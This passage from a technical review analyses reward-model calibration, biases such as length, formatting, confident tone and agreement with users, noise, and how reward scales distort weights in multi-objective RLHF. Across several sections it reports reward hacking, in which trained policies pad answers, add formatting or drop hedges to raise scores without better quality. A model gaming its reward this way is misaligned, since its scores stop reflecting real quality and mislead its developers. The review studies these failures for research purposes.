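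The scale of a calibrated reward model depends on how accurately the model identifies the better response, as well as on how noisy the raters are. Suppose that in every pair of a safety test set, 90% of raters prefer the safer response. A strong reward model always scores the safer response higher, by 2.2 points. A weak one relies on a cue that points to the safer response only 75% of the time. Raters prefer the response it scores higher in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of cases, so its calibrated gap is 0.85 points. Both models have zero ECE on the same objective with the same raters, but the strong model's scale is 2.6 times as wide. A developer who replaced the weak model with the strong one and kept the old weights would unintentionally increase the effective weight of safety.

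An ECE of zero doesn't show how to weight one objective against another either, since the formatting and safety models that each correctly predicted a 90-to-10 split would both have an ECE of zero, regardless of how much each objective matters.

Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin. If a bin holds equal numbers of pairs about cooking and tax, and the model is 70% confident on each pair but right on 90% of the cooking pairs and 50% of the tax pairs, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. The score gaps are still too small for cooking and too large for tax.

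### Results on benchmark pairs

*RewardUQ*, the broadest of these comparisons, covers four kinds of reward model that also estimate their own uncertainty. Two are ensembles, which average the scores of several versions and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. One ensemble puts 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the other trains eight sets of lightweight adapters inside it. The third kind derives scores from the probabilities of a fine-tuned policy and estimates uncertainty from how much the scores change when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The fourth fits a single linear layer and uses Bayesian methods to estimate the uncertainty in its parameters. The underlying language models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the training sets from 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons.

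On RewardBench, a standard test with separate categories for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, the ECE was mostly below 10%. No design was consistently best on a combined score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The size of the language model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the design. The researchers first discarded any setting with an ECE above 5% on validation data, so the calibration results look somewhat better than they would for an arbitrary reward model. They also computed the ECE within each category and then averaged, so the result can't show whether safety is worse calibrated than chat.

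The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%. Like the weak safety model above, these models had acceptable calibration but small score gaps. If a developer combines a small safety model with a large helpfulness model at equal weights, helpfulness may therefore get a larger effective weight, even though both models have a low ECE.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, report a much lower figure. They trained their reward model on 186,000 examples from real conversations instead of on comparisons. A language model judged from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer, and the reward model learned to predict that satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. To test calibration on RM-Bench, another set of response pairs, they converted score gaps to confidence with

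$$\text{confidence}=\sigma(a\cdot\text{gap}+b),$$

fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs, and measured the ECE on the other half. It was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, a public reward model from 2024.

A weighted sum needs the multiplier $a$ but doesn't have it. A reward model whose raw scores were already in log-odds would need $a=1$, and $b=0$ because equal scores should predict an even split. By fitting $a$, Peng and colleagues concede that the raw unit has no fixed meaning, and the 2.76% applies to the corrected gaps. Their other results suggest that the correction was large. About half of the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of those. As raw log-odds, a gap of 0.2 would predict only 55% accuracy, while 87% corresponds to a gap of 1.9. The raw scores in a weighted sum would therefore probably be several times too small to be log-odds. Another reward model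 would need its own $a$, and a fit on RM-Bench pairs might not hold for other prompts.

The same researchers also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. They took 948 conversations in which the user had reacted well or badly, and calculated how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one to a different prompt. Their model did much better than reward models trained on comparisons. We would expect this because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt, but the test also favours their model, which was trained on the same kind of labels from the same source. Comparability across prompts doesn't affect a weighted sum, because the offsets cancel.

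*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports the largest improvement. Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of producing a single score. Training on comparisons raises the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. An extended version also learns from labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which push the probability towards ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.72% for the baseline, 10.62% after training on comparisons, and 5.18% with the quality labels.

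The 26.72% error is for a baseline listed as Qwen-2.5-32B, the name of the general language model that the other two build on, so it shouldn't be read as the error of a standard reward model. The paper's own Bradley–Terry reward model has a different label and doesn't appear in this comparison. The researchers also grouped the nine ratings into the three quality levels before computing the ECE. The figures therefore seem to show how well calibrated each model is when it rates a response as bad, normal or good, not when it predicts the winner of a comparison. A model trained on quality labels has an obvious advantage on such a test.

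### Helpfulness and harmlessness measured separately

An older study gives separate figures for two objectives. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, fitted one reward model to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another to its harmlessness comparisons. They did this with three base models and tested each reward model on about 2,300 pairs from its own objective:

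| Base model | ECE for helpfulness | ECE for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.60% | 2.13% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.91% | 0.57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81% | 2.25% |

The errors are small, and neither objective is consistently worse. With this many pairs, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of 1% or slightly more by chance, so much of the difference between the columns may be noise.

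The figures may also be too good. The 7B helpfulness model favoured the right response in 73% of pairs. Among those pairs, the 223 largest gaps between the two scores averaged only 1.15 points, which corresponds to a confidence of 76%. For the average confidence to come within a point of 73%, nearly all the gaps would have to be about as large as these. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the scores before computing the ECE, but their formula includes no such step.

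Their other comparisons show that accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. When they trained a single 7B reward model on five datasets together, its average accuracy was 70.1%, slightly better than the 69.3% of models trained on one dataset each, but its average ECE was worse, at 5.7% compared with 3.3%.

Zeng and colleagues also ran five reward models over the same harmlessness pairs. All five started from Pythia-1.4B and used the same loss, but each was trained on a different dataset. Their score gaps had quite different averages and spreads, and these differences must come mainly from the training comparisons. Measuring each model's ECE on its own test data would not reveal them.

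### Scores compared with ranks and ratings

Quantile calibration needs a different test because it concerns a response's rank among the reference policy's responses. Balashankar and colleagues took ten random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness test data, sampled 100 responses to each from the reference policy, and plotted the reward scores against their ranks. If the scores already matched the quantiles, the points for every prompt would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts they were far from it, and the distance varied by prompt.

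A reward model can fail this test even if it predicts every preference probability correctly. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers to a question are about equally good and ten are nonsense. Accurate scores would put the 90 good answers close together, while their ranks would be evenly spaced. The result shows that a one-point rise in helpfulness can mean different things on different prompts, not that the helpfulness model misjudged raters' preferences. On one question it might move a response past 40% of the reference policy's answers, and on another past only 5%. No single multiplier for the whole reward model can correct for this difference, which is a reason to convert scores to ranks prompt by prompt, as Balashankar and colleagues go on to do. However, they tested only ten prompts and one objective, and judged the deviations from a plot.

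Meta reported a more favourable result in 2023 for its two Llama 2 reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Three annotators rated the quality of answers to test prompts on a seven-point scale. The reward scores tracked these ratings well enough that Meta called the models well calibrated overall. On the same basis, it treated the score of a single response as meaningful, even though the models had been trained only on comparisons between responses.

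The two findings are compatible. Scores can rise steadily with human ratings and still be unevenly spaced compared with ranks. Agreement with ratings also doesn't imply a low ECE, because doubling every score would not change the agreement but would make the predicted probabilities more extreme. Meta also deliberately moved the scores away from plain log-odds in training. According to Zeng and colleagues, the loss required a larger gap between clearly different responses than between similar ones. This may have made the scores a better measure of how much better one response was than another, but only within each objective.

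### From test data to a policy in training

During RLHF, the policy changes to raise the reward model's scores, and this change alone can make the reward model's calibration worse. In the invented example at the start of this section, 40% of the pairs were in the lowest bin, 40% in the middle and 20% in the highest. Suppose that after some training we compare the policy's new responses with reference answers. Most of them now outscore the references by a wide margin, so 5% of the pairs fall in the lowest bin, 15% in the middle and 80% in the highest. Even if the accuracy in each bin stays the same, the ECE rises from 4.8 to 10.4 points, because most pairs are now in the bin where the model is most overconfident. The accuracy in the highest bin may fall too, since training encourages every response that scores well, including those that score well by mistake.

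Calibration differs between policies in practice. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) trained reward models to estimate the probability that a coding agent had fixed a software problem. With the best mix of training data, the ECE was 8.0% on attempts by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and 12.1% on attempts by a stronger one, Qwen3-Coder-Max. The ECE was higher for the stronger agent at all five ratios of successful to failed training attempts that the paper tested. With one success for every eight failures, it was 34.9% for the weaker agent and 54.1% for the stronger.

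A likely explanation is that a reward model trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure, and so underestimates an agent that often succeeds. If so, the same reward model's predictions would gradually become too low as a policy improved during training. This problem affects Bradley–Terry scores less, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, though a change in their scale would not.

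The effect of miscalibration depends on what the training algorithm does with the scores. Zeng and colleagues used Alpaca, a small chat model, to generate four responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response. They compared two reward models that had almost the same accuracy (72.3% and 72.4%) but ECEs of 1.4% and 2.8%. With GPT-4 as judge, the policy trained with the better-calibrated reward model was preferred in 45% of comparisons and the other policy in 32%. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern with other reward models and concluded that calibration is linked to the quality of the trained policy.

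But picking the best of four responses depends only on the order of their scores, so calibration can't have caused the difference in this experiment. The two reward models must have ordered some responses differently, and whatever improved the ordering may also have improved the calibration. Shum and colleagues found that a reward model's calibration can get much worse while its selections get only slightly worse. Changing the mix of training data from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures raised the ECE on the weaker agent from 8.0% to 34.9%, but when the reward model picked the best of 32 attempts, the agent's success rate fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

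In reinforcement learning the size of the scores matters as well as their order, and the same researchers saw a much larger effect there. Two of their early reward models were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one had a third of the other's ECE. A coding agent trained with the better-calibrated model as its reward improved steadily, while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed. However, the better-calibrated model was also better at telling successes from failures in general, with a 9.5 percentage point higher chance of scoring a random success above a random failure. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the collapse was due to poor calibration.

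Meta's developers worried that their reward scores would become less reliable once the policy was trained to maximise them. They compared the scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. They suggested that repeatedly updating the models may have helped. But when they compared Llama 2's chat models with ChatGPT, their own reward models gave Llama 2 a larger lead than GPT-4 did as a judge. A developer using two reward models in a weighted sum would have to repeat such checks for each objective during training, because the two scales may drift by different factors.

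## What biases and noise do the scores carry, and do these differ between objectives?

Reward models tend to overrate responses for features such as length, formatting and a confident tone, and their scores are also noisy. Both problems appear to be worse for some objectives than for others, although most of the evidence comes from reward models that give a single overall score. When a developer adds several scores together, independent noise partly averages out, but biases that the reward models share accumulate.

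We can split a score into four parts:

$$r(x,y)=V(x,y)+b(x)+c\,\phi(x,y)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $V$ is the response's true value on the objective, $b(x)$ is an error shared by every response to the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The feature $\phi$ might be the response's length, in which case $c$ is the undeserved bonus for each unit of length. The shared error $b(x)$ cancels in training, but the feature bonus cancels only if all the responses to a prompt have the same amount of the feature. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 words, and the KL penalty has $\beta=0.1$. Each extra 100 words then multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7, and an extra 300 words multiply it by about 20.

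Measurements of bias can be wrong if they mix the two kinds of error. The correlation between scores and length across a whole dataset includes $b(x)$, because some prompts call for long answers and a reward model may score all the answers to those prompts highly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions, the correction cut the average strength of this overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models' corrected scores were negatively correlated with length, and for three of these models the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A policy trained on the corrected scores would therefore have learned to write answers that were too short.

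### Length, formatting and tone

A reward model that scores lists highly isn't biased if people also find lists more useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with human judges on the same pairs. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as lists, jargon or vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed more than half the time. (The paper calls this rate "miscalibration", but it doesn't involve predicted probabilities.) Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

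The training data probably explains part of this. When only one response in a training comparison used jargon, annotators chose it slightly more often than not (54.4% of the time). Jargon may often have come with better content, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead of the content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for features as small as exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

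Length bias can favour short answers as well as long ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with three answers: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. If length had no effect, both correct versions would beat the incorrect answer equally often. With an older reward model, the padded version beat it far more often than the short correct version did. With several newer models, the short correct version won more often, and the incorrect answer sometimes outscored the padded correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

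All five models also penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average, and wrong answers scored higher when they were stated without hedging. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models' scores favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions that each model otherwise got right.

These experiments use artificial rewrites, but the biases also appear when reward models are tested against people's real choices. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) collected pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena in which users had preferred the shorter or plainer one. Five reward models agreed with the users on only 20% to 51% of these pairs, while random guessing would agree on 50%. The rates would be much higher on ordinary pairs, since the test includes only pairs where favoring length or style leads to the wrong choice. These reward models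 compute the score as a weighted combination of the network's internal features, so *BiasReducer* could reduce the part of the weights that tracked length, confidence and similar attributes without retraining the network. Agreement rose by 18 percentage points on average, but two of the models still agreed with users less than 45% of the time.

### Reward models that overvalue particular language models

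Some reward models give unusually high scores to everything a particular language model writes. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, detected this by comparing reward scores with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which summarise users' votes and imply a win rate for any two language models. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that developers had already trained on preferences, had a rating of 1216, and GPT-4o-mini had 1272. The first should therefore win

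$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1272-1216)/400}}\approx 42\%$$

of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues measured how far a reward model departs from this with a "mismatch degree", the difference between the two win rates divided by the larger of the expected win and loss rates. For Skywork-Reward, a widely used public reward model, the mismatch was 0.639. Its scores therefore implied a win rate of about $0.42+0.639\times0.58=79\%$. Three of the other four reward models they tested implied win rates of 71% to 74%.

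To correct this, Zhu and colleagues found the constant that would make Gemma's win rate match its Elo rating, added it to all of Gemma's scores, used the adjusted scores to relabel a set of comparisons, and retrained the reward model on the new labels. Skywork-Reward's mismatch fell to 0.03. Emojis had appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones under the original labels, but appeared 0.61 times as often under the corrected labels. The preference for bold text also reversed, while the ratio for length hardly changed. The reward model had therefore overvalued Gemma at least partly because of its style. Because the method treats Arena votes as the truth, it would not correct any bias toward style that the voters share.

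If a reward model added the same bonus to every response from one language model, the bonus would cancel when that model was the policy in training. A bonus for that model's style would not cancel, because a policy's responses vary in how many emojis and how much bold text they contain, and any policy can learn to add more.

The mismatch also varied by task, from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Unless users' real preferences between the two language models vary just as much, the reward model is more biased on some kinds of task than on others.

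### What happens to biases in a weighted sum

Suppose $K$ reward models each give a bonus of $c_k$ for every 100 words of length $L$. Their weighted sum is

$$\sum_k w_k r_k=\sum_k w_k V_k+\Big(\sum_k w_k c_k\Big)L$$

plus noise and a constant for the prompt. The term in brackets is a length bonus that nobody chose. If the helpfulness model adds 0.3 points per 100 words and the accuracy model adds 0.2, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a bonus of 0.25. An answer with 400 words of padding gains a full point.

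Shared biases matter more as the number of objectives grows. Suppose each score is the sum of an independent true quality with a variance of 1 and a bonus of 0.2 for each standard deviation of length. Length then accounts for about 4% of the variance in a single score. When ten such scores are added, the true qualities partly offset each other and contribute a variance of 10. The length bonuses always add, giving 2 points per standard deviation and a variance of 4, so length accounts for 29% of the variance in the sum.

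If the biases differ between objectives, the weights also determine the size and direction of the combined bias. Suppose the helpfulness model adds 0.3 points per 100 words and the safety model subtracts 0.3. Equal weights cancel the bias, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 add 0.18 points per 100 words. A developer who raises the weight on helpfulness would get longer answers as well as more helpful ones, and might think the extra length was part of being helpful.

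Some evidence suggests that length affects objectives differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on checklists that required some things to be present in an answer and others to be absent. Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across 500 prompts at eight stages of training, longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with how many of the other criteria they met. Helpfulness usually depends on what an answer includes, and safety often depends on what it leaves out, so length might raise helpfulness scores more than safety scores. Not all of this is bias, because a longer answer really can cover more of the required points.

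An obvious remedy is to add brevity as another objective, but this can shift the problem to a different feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the reward

$$R=r-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

where a token is a word or part of a word. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left both at their original levels. A likely reason is that hedging takes up words and reward models already penalise it, so dropping the hedges improved both parts of the reward. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy, but it can't show whether the greater confidence was responsible.

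### Some objectives are easier to score than others

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on pairs of responses that often differ only in a subtle error. Zhu and colleagues tested five reward models on it. Before any correction, the models were right on 89% to 96% of safety pairs, but on only 57% to 63% of mathematics pairs and 53% to 57% of code pairs. Guessing would get 50%. Harmful content is often easy to recognise, whereas finding a bug requires following the code. Xing's work on inattentive raters suggests that human labels may also be noisier for harder tasks.

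Style accounts for some of these errors. The benchmark includes each response in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the correct response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy pairs, while the incorrect response has it in the hard pairs. The same five models were right on 82% to 91% of the easy pairs but only 37% to 50% of the hard ones.

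Giving each attribute its own score doesn't necessarily separate substance from style. *RM-Bench* also tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. The correctness score identified the better response in simpler cases regardless of length, but it missed subtle errors in mathematics and code.

Reliability varies even among safety criteria. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs against each rule. They compared each rule's accuracy with the entropy of its ratings. Accuracy is how often the response that people preferred got the higher rating, and entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible values. Entropy is 1.61 for a rule that uses five ratings equally often, and 0.33 for a rule that gives one rating 90%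 of the time and another 10%.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons, −0.96 on a second safety dataset, and −0.93 on the two combined. Li and colleagues therefore gave each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is its entropy. This gives the 90-to-10 rule 1.9 times the weight of the evenly spread one. On the safety part of RewardBench, the resulting reward model was right on 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. With a different base model, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%.

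These results show that some rules predict people's choices much better than others, but not necessarily that the less predictive rules have noisier ratings. People compared the responses on overall safety, so a privacy rule could have low accuracy simply because few of the pairs involved private information, even if every privacy rating was correct. Entropy doesn't measure noise directly either, since the ratings of a careful judge who distinguishes five levels of harm have higher entropy than those of a careless judge who rates nearly everything as safe. Li and colleagues' theorem explaining why training would ignore high-entropy rules assumes that such rules can't tell better responses from worse ones, which is the point in question.

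Weighting objectives by entropy is also different from weighting them by importance. Someone who cares most about privacy might accept a lower weight for an unreliable privacy score without considering privacy any less important.

### How noise in one score affects both objectives

A simple example shows how much noise can cost. Suppose two objectives have independent true qualities $V_1$ and $V_2$, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first reward model measures $V_1$ perfectly. The second reports $V_2+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with a variance of 3. With equal weights, the sum is

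$$S=V_1+V_2+\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(S)=1+1+3=5 .$$

Now pick responses whose sum is two standard deviations above average, so that $S=2\sqrt5\approx4.47$. This is roughly what we would get on average by keeping the best of 27 responses. For normal variables, the expected value of $V_1$ given the sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_1\mid S]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V_1,S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\,S=\frac{1}{5}\cdot 2\sqrt5\approx0.89 .$$

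The covariance is 1 because $V_1$ is independent of the other two terms. The same calculation gives 0.89 for $V_2$. Without the noise, the variance of the sum would be 2 and the selected responses would have $S=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. The expected improvement in each objective would then be

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot2\sqrt2=\sqrt2\approx1.41 .$$

The noise therefore removes 37% of the improvement in both objectives, including the one the first model measures perfectly. Of the 4.47 points by which the selected responses beat the average, 2.68 come from noise in the second score. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the second objective had improved by $0.89+2.68=3.58$ points, four times as much as the first.

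If the developer values the two objectives equally and wants the largest total improvement, the second score should get a quarter of the first one's weight, because the best estimate of $V_2$ from its noisy score is a quarter of that score. Rescaling the two scores to the same spread would only halve the second score's weight. With the quarter weight, the selected responses would improve by 1.79 on the first objective and 0.45 on the second, for a total of 2.24 instead of 1.79. But the weights of 1 and 0.25 would not mean that the developer cared four times as much about the first objective. The second objective would also improve only half as much as before, so discounting unreliable scores can leave an important but hard-to-measure objective neglected.

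### Why optimisation makes errors worse

In the Gaussian example, stronger selection always helps. Responses scoring four standard deviations above average have twice the true improvement of those at two, but also twice the error in their scores. In practice, true quality often rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps climbing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 and found that the gap between reward and true quality grew predictably as optimisation got stronger. Later studies found similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in methods that only choose among finished responses.

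During training, a policy moves towards unusual responses. The reward model learned from few comparisons like them, so its errors there tend to be larger, and training reinforces the responses it scores too highly. A feature can also keep raising the score after it stops being useful. The first 100 extra words of an answer may add a helpful example and the next 500 only padding, but a reward model that learned to associate length with quality may score both as improvements.

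A policy trained on a weighted sum of reward models can exploit any of them. Training raises the total in whatever way is easiest, so if a few extra headings raise the formatting score while the accuracy score rises only with better reasoning, much of the early gain may come from formatting. A low weight on formatting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Tests on fixed data can miss these failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a bias correction can look identical on a fixed test set whether it succeeds, shifts the bias to another feature, or makes true quality worse, because the outcome depends on which responses the policy tends to write, and the test set lacks that information. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model and then checking how length, confidence and agreement with the user have changed.

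### Can several objectives make a reward model harder to exploit?

Scoring several attributes might also make reward models harder to exploit. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy can't easily raise its scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence together without writing better responses. They tested this out of distribution, with the policy's prompts drawn from a different collection than the reward models' training data. Both the policy and the reward models started from Gemma-2B, a small language model. Scores from a larger "gold" reward model, trained on the same collection as the policy's prompts, stood in for true quality.

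Existing defences did poorly. One method, which trains separate scores for quality and length, raised the gold score slightly in best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses, but lowered it in PPO training. Another, which also trains the reward model to generate text, had the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues averaged an ordinary Bradley–Terry score with scores from a separate model trained on attribute ratings. This beat both defences, and the gold score rose steadily, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone.

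They blame the attribute model, which had much less training data. In a separate test with a 7B base model, a reward model trained only on attribute ratings scored 52.0% on RM-Bench, barely better than guessing. As in the Gaussian example, adding an unreliable score to a better one can make the combined score less accurate than the better one alone.

Their solution is to train one network with two outputs. One output learns from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns to predict the attribute ratings. Joint training raised the attribute output's accuracy on RM-Bench to 64.4%. In the out-of-distribution tests, the joint model had the highest gold scores in both PPO and best-of-n selection. With reward models based on the larger Mistral-7B, the ordinary reward model no longer showed clear signs of exploitation, but the joint model still did better.

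The policy did about as well when trained only on the joint model's Bradley–Terry score as when the reward also included the attribute scores. This suggests that most of the protection came from what the shared network learned about quality rather than from balancing several scores. Zhang and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a high Bradley–Terry score from the joint model guarantees a minimum average attribute score. But the average can meet that minimum even when one attribute is very poor, so the guarantee wouldn't stop a policy from trading accuracy for coherence. The gold standard is also a reward model, and if it shares a bias towards long answers, some of the measured improvement may just be extra length.

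## What does a weight do when the reward scales differ?

In a weighted sum, the scale of each score acts as a second, unstated weight. If noisier labels halve the scale of one reward model's scores, its objective counts half as much, even though the developers' weights haven't changed. Developers can compensate by tuning the weights until the policy behaves well. That can work for a fixed system, but the tuned weights then reflect the reward models' scales as well as the developers' priorities.

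### Rescaling a score changes its weight

With a weighted sum as the reward, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Now replace each reward model with one that spaces the responses to a prompt in the same proportions but has a different unit and zero. Its scores are $a_k r_k(x,y)+b_k(x)$, with $a_k>0$. The sum in the exponent becomes

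$$\sum_k w_k\big(a_k r_k+b_k(x)\big)=\sum_k (w_k a_k)\,r_k+\sum_k w_k b_k(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels. The scale factors $a_k$ remain, so training on the new scores with weights $w_k$ gives the same policy as training on the old scores with weights $w_k a_k$.

Multiplying every reward by the same factor $a$ has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $a$. A larger $a$ moves the policy further from the reference policy, but the rate at which one objective offsets another stays the same. Multiplying two rewards by different factors, $a_1$ and $a_2$, changes that rate from $w_1/w_2$ to $w_1a_1/(w_2a_2)$.

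Suppose a developer sets weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. One response leads another by 3 points on helpfulness and trails it by 1 point on safety. It wins, because

$$0.3\times 3-0.7\times 1=0.2 .$$

Now suppose that the raters had judged helpfulness with twice as much noise, which would have halved the helpfulness scale. The lead shrinks to 1.5 points, and the same response loses:

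$$0.3\times 1.5-0.7\times 1=-0.25 .$$

The developer's weights and the quality of the two responses are the same in both cases. But with $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the first response's relative probability by about 7 in the first case and divides it by about 12 in the second.

A much smaller change in the labels, with about four raters in a hundred switching their votes, would have reversed the policy's preference. The two responses tie when the helpfulness lead is 2.33 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 3 points means that 95% of raters find the first response more helpful, and a lead of 2.33 means that 91% do.

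With the halved scale, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same effect as weights of 0.15 and 0.7 on the original scores, a split of about 18 to 82. To restore the original trade-off, the developer would need weights in the ratio of 0.6 to 0.7, or about 0.46 and 0.54 if they must sum to one. Anyone reading those weights would think the developer cared about the two objectives almost equally.

A weighted sum ranks the responses to a prompt the same way wherever each score's zero is set, because it adds the scores. As Wang and colleagues point out, any non-linear transformation of a Bradley–Terry score is sensitive to the constant that the data leave undetermined. One non-linear rule is maximin, which judges each response by its worst score. If response A scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and response B scores 2 on both, maximin picks B. Add 5 to both safety scores and it picks A, because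 helpfulness is now the lower score for both responses. Since the constant can differ for every prompt, maximin might in effect consider only helpfulness on cooking questions and only safety on tax questions. A rule with a fixed cutoff also depends on the constant. Both rules are still sensitive to the units of the scores, as the weighted sum is.

### How the spread of a score affects the advantage

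Algorithms such as GRPO don't compute the exact solution, but the scales affect them in a similar way. Take a group of responses to one prompt, and write each score as

$$r_k=\mu_k+\sigma_k z_k ,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score in the group, and $z_k$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response beats the mean. GRPO adds up the weighted scores, subtracts the mean of the total and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage is therefore

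$$A=\sum_k \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sigma}\,z_k .$$

The division by $\sigma$ affects all the objectives equally, so the effective weight of an objective is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$.

A score can have a small spread for two reasons. The reward model may score on a small scale, so the low effective weight is an accident of training. Or the responses may really be similar, as when every sampled answer to a gardening question is about equally safe. In that case safety should have little influence, because there is little safety to gain. We can't tell which reason applies from the standard deviation alone.

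Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure an objective's influence by the correlation between its score and the advantage. For an unweighted sum and a very large group, their first theorem gives

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},\qquad X_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j).$$

The formula's numerator is the covariance of one reward with the total, which equals that reward's variance plus its covariances with the other rewards. Dividing by $\sigma$ accounts for GRPO's rescaling of the total, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ turns the covariance into a correlation. For a weighted sum, we apply the formula to the weighted scores.

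When the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Ichihara and colleagues simulate two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the wide reward and 0.20 with the narrow one. To give both the same influence, a developer would have to give the narrow reward five times the weight.

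The covariance term matters when objectives conflict. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, describe their helpfulness and harmlessness rewards as anti-correlated, since a harmless reply is often an uninformative one. Suppose that one score has a standard deviation of 1, the other has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.6. Their covariance is −1.2, and the total has a variance of $1+4-2.4=2.6$. For the narrow score, the theorem gives

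$$\frac{1-1.2}{\sqrt{2.6}\times 1}\approx-0.12 ,$$

compared with 0.87 for the wide one. Responses that do well on the narrow objective now tend to have a slightly negative advantage, although both objectives have the same positive weight. This happens whenever the correlation is below minus the ratio of the narrow spread to the wide one, which is −0.5 here. If a point on each scale is worth the same, the developer should accept this result, because the wide objective really does have more at stake. If the wide score merely has a larger unit, training is sacrificing one objective to an artefact.

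The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. Ichihara and colleagues used groups of eight in most experiments, and in a group that small the spreads and covariances vary by chance from prompt to prompt. Each objective's effective weight therefore also varies around the average that the scales imply.

### When the wider score dominates training

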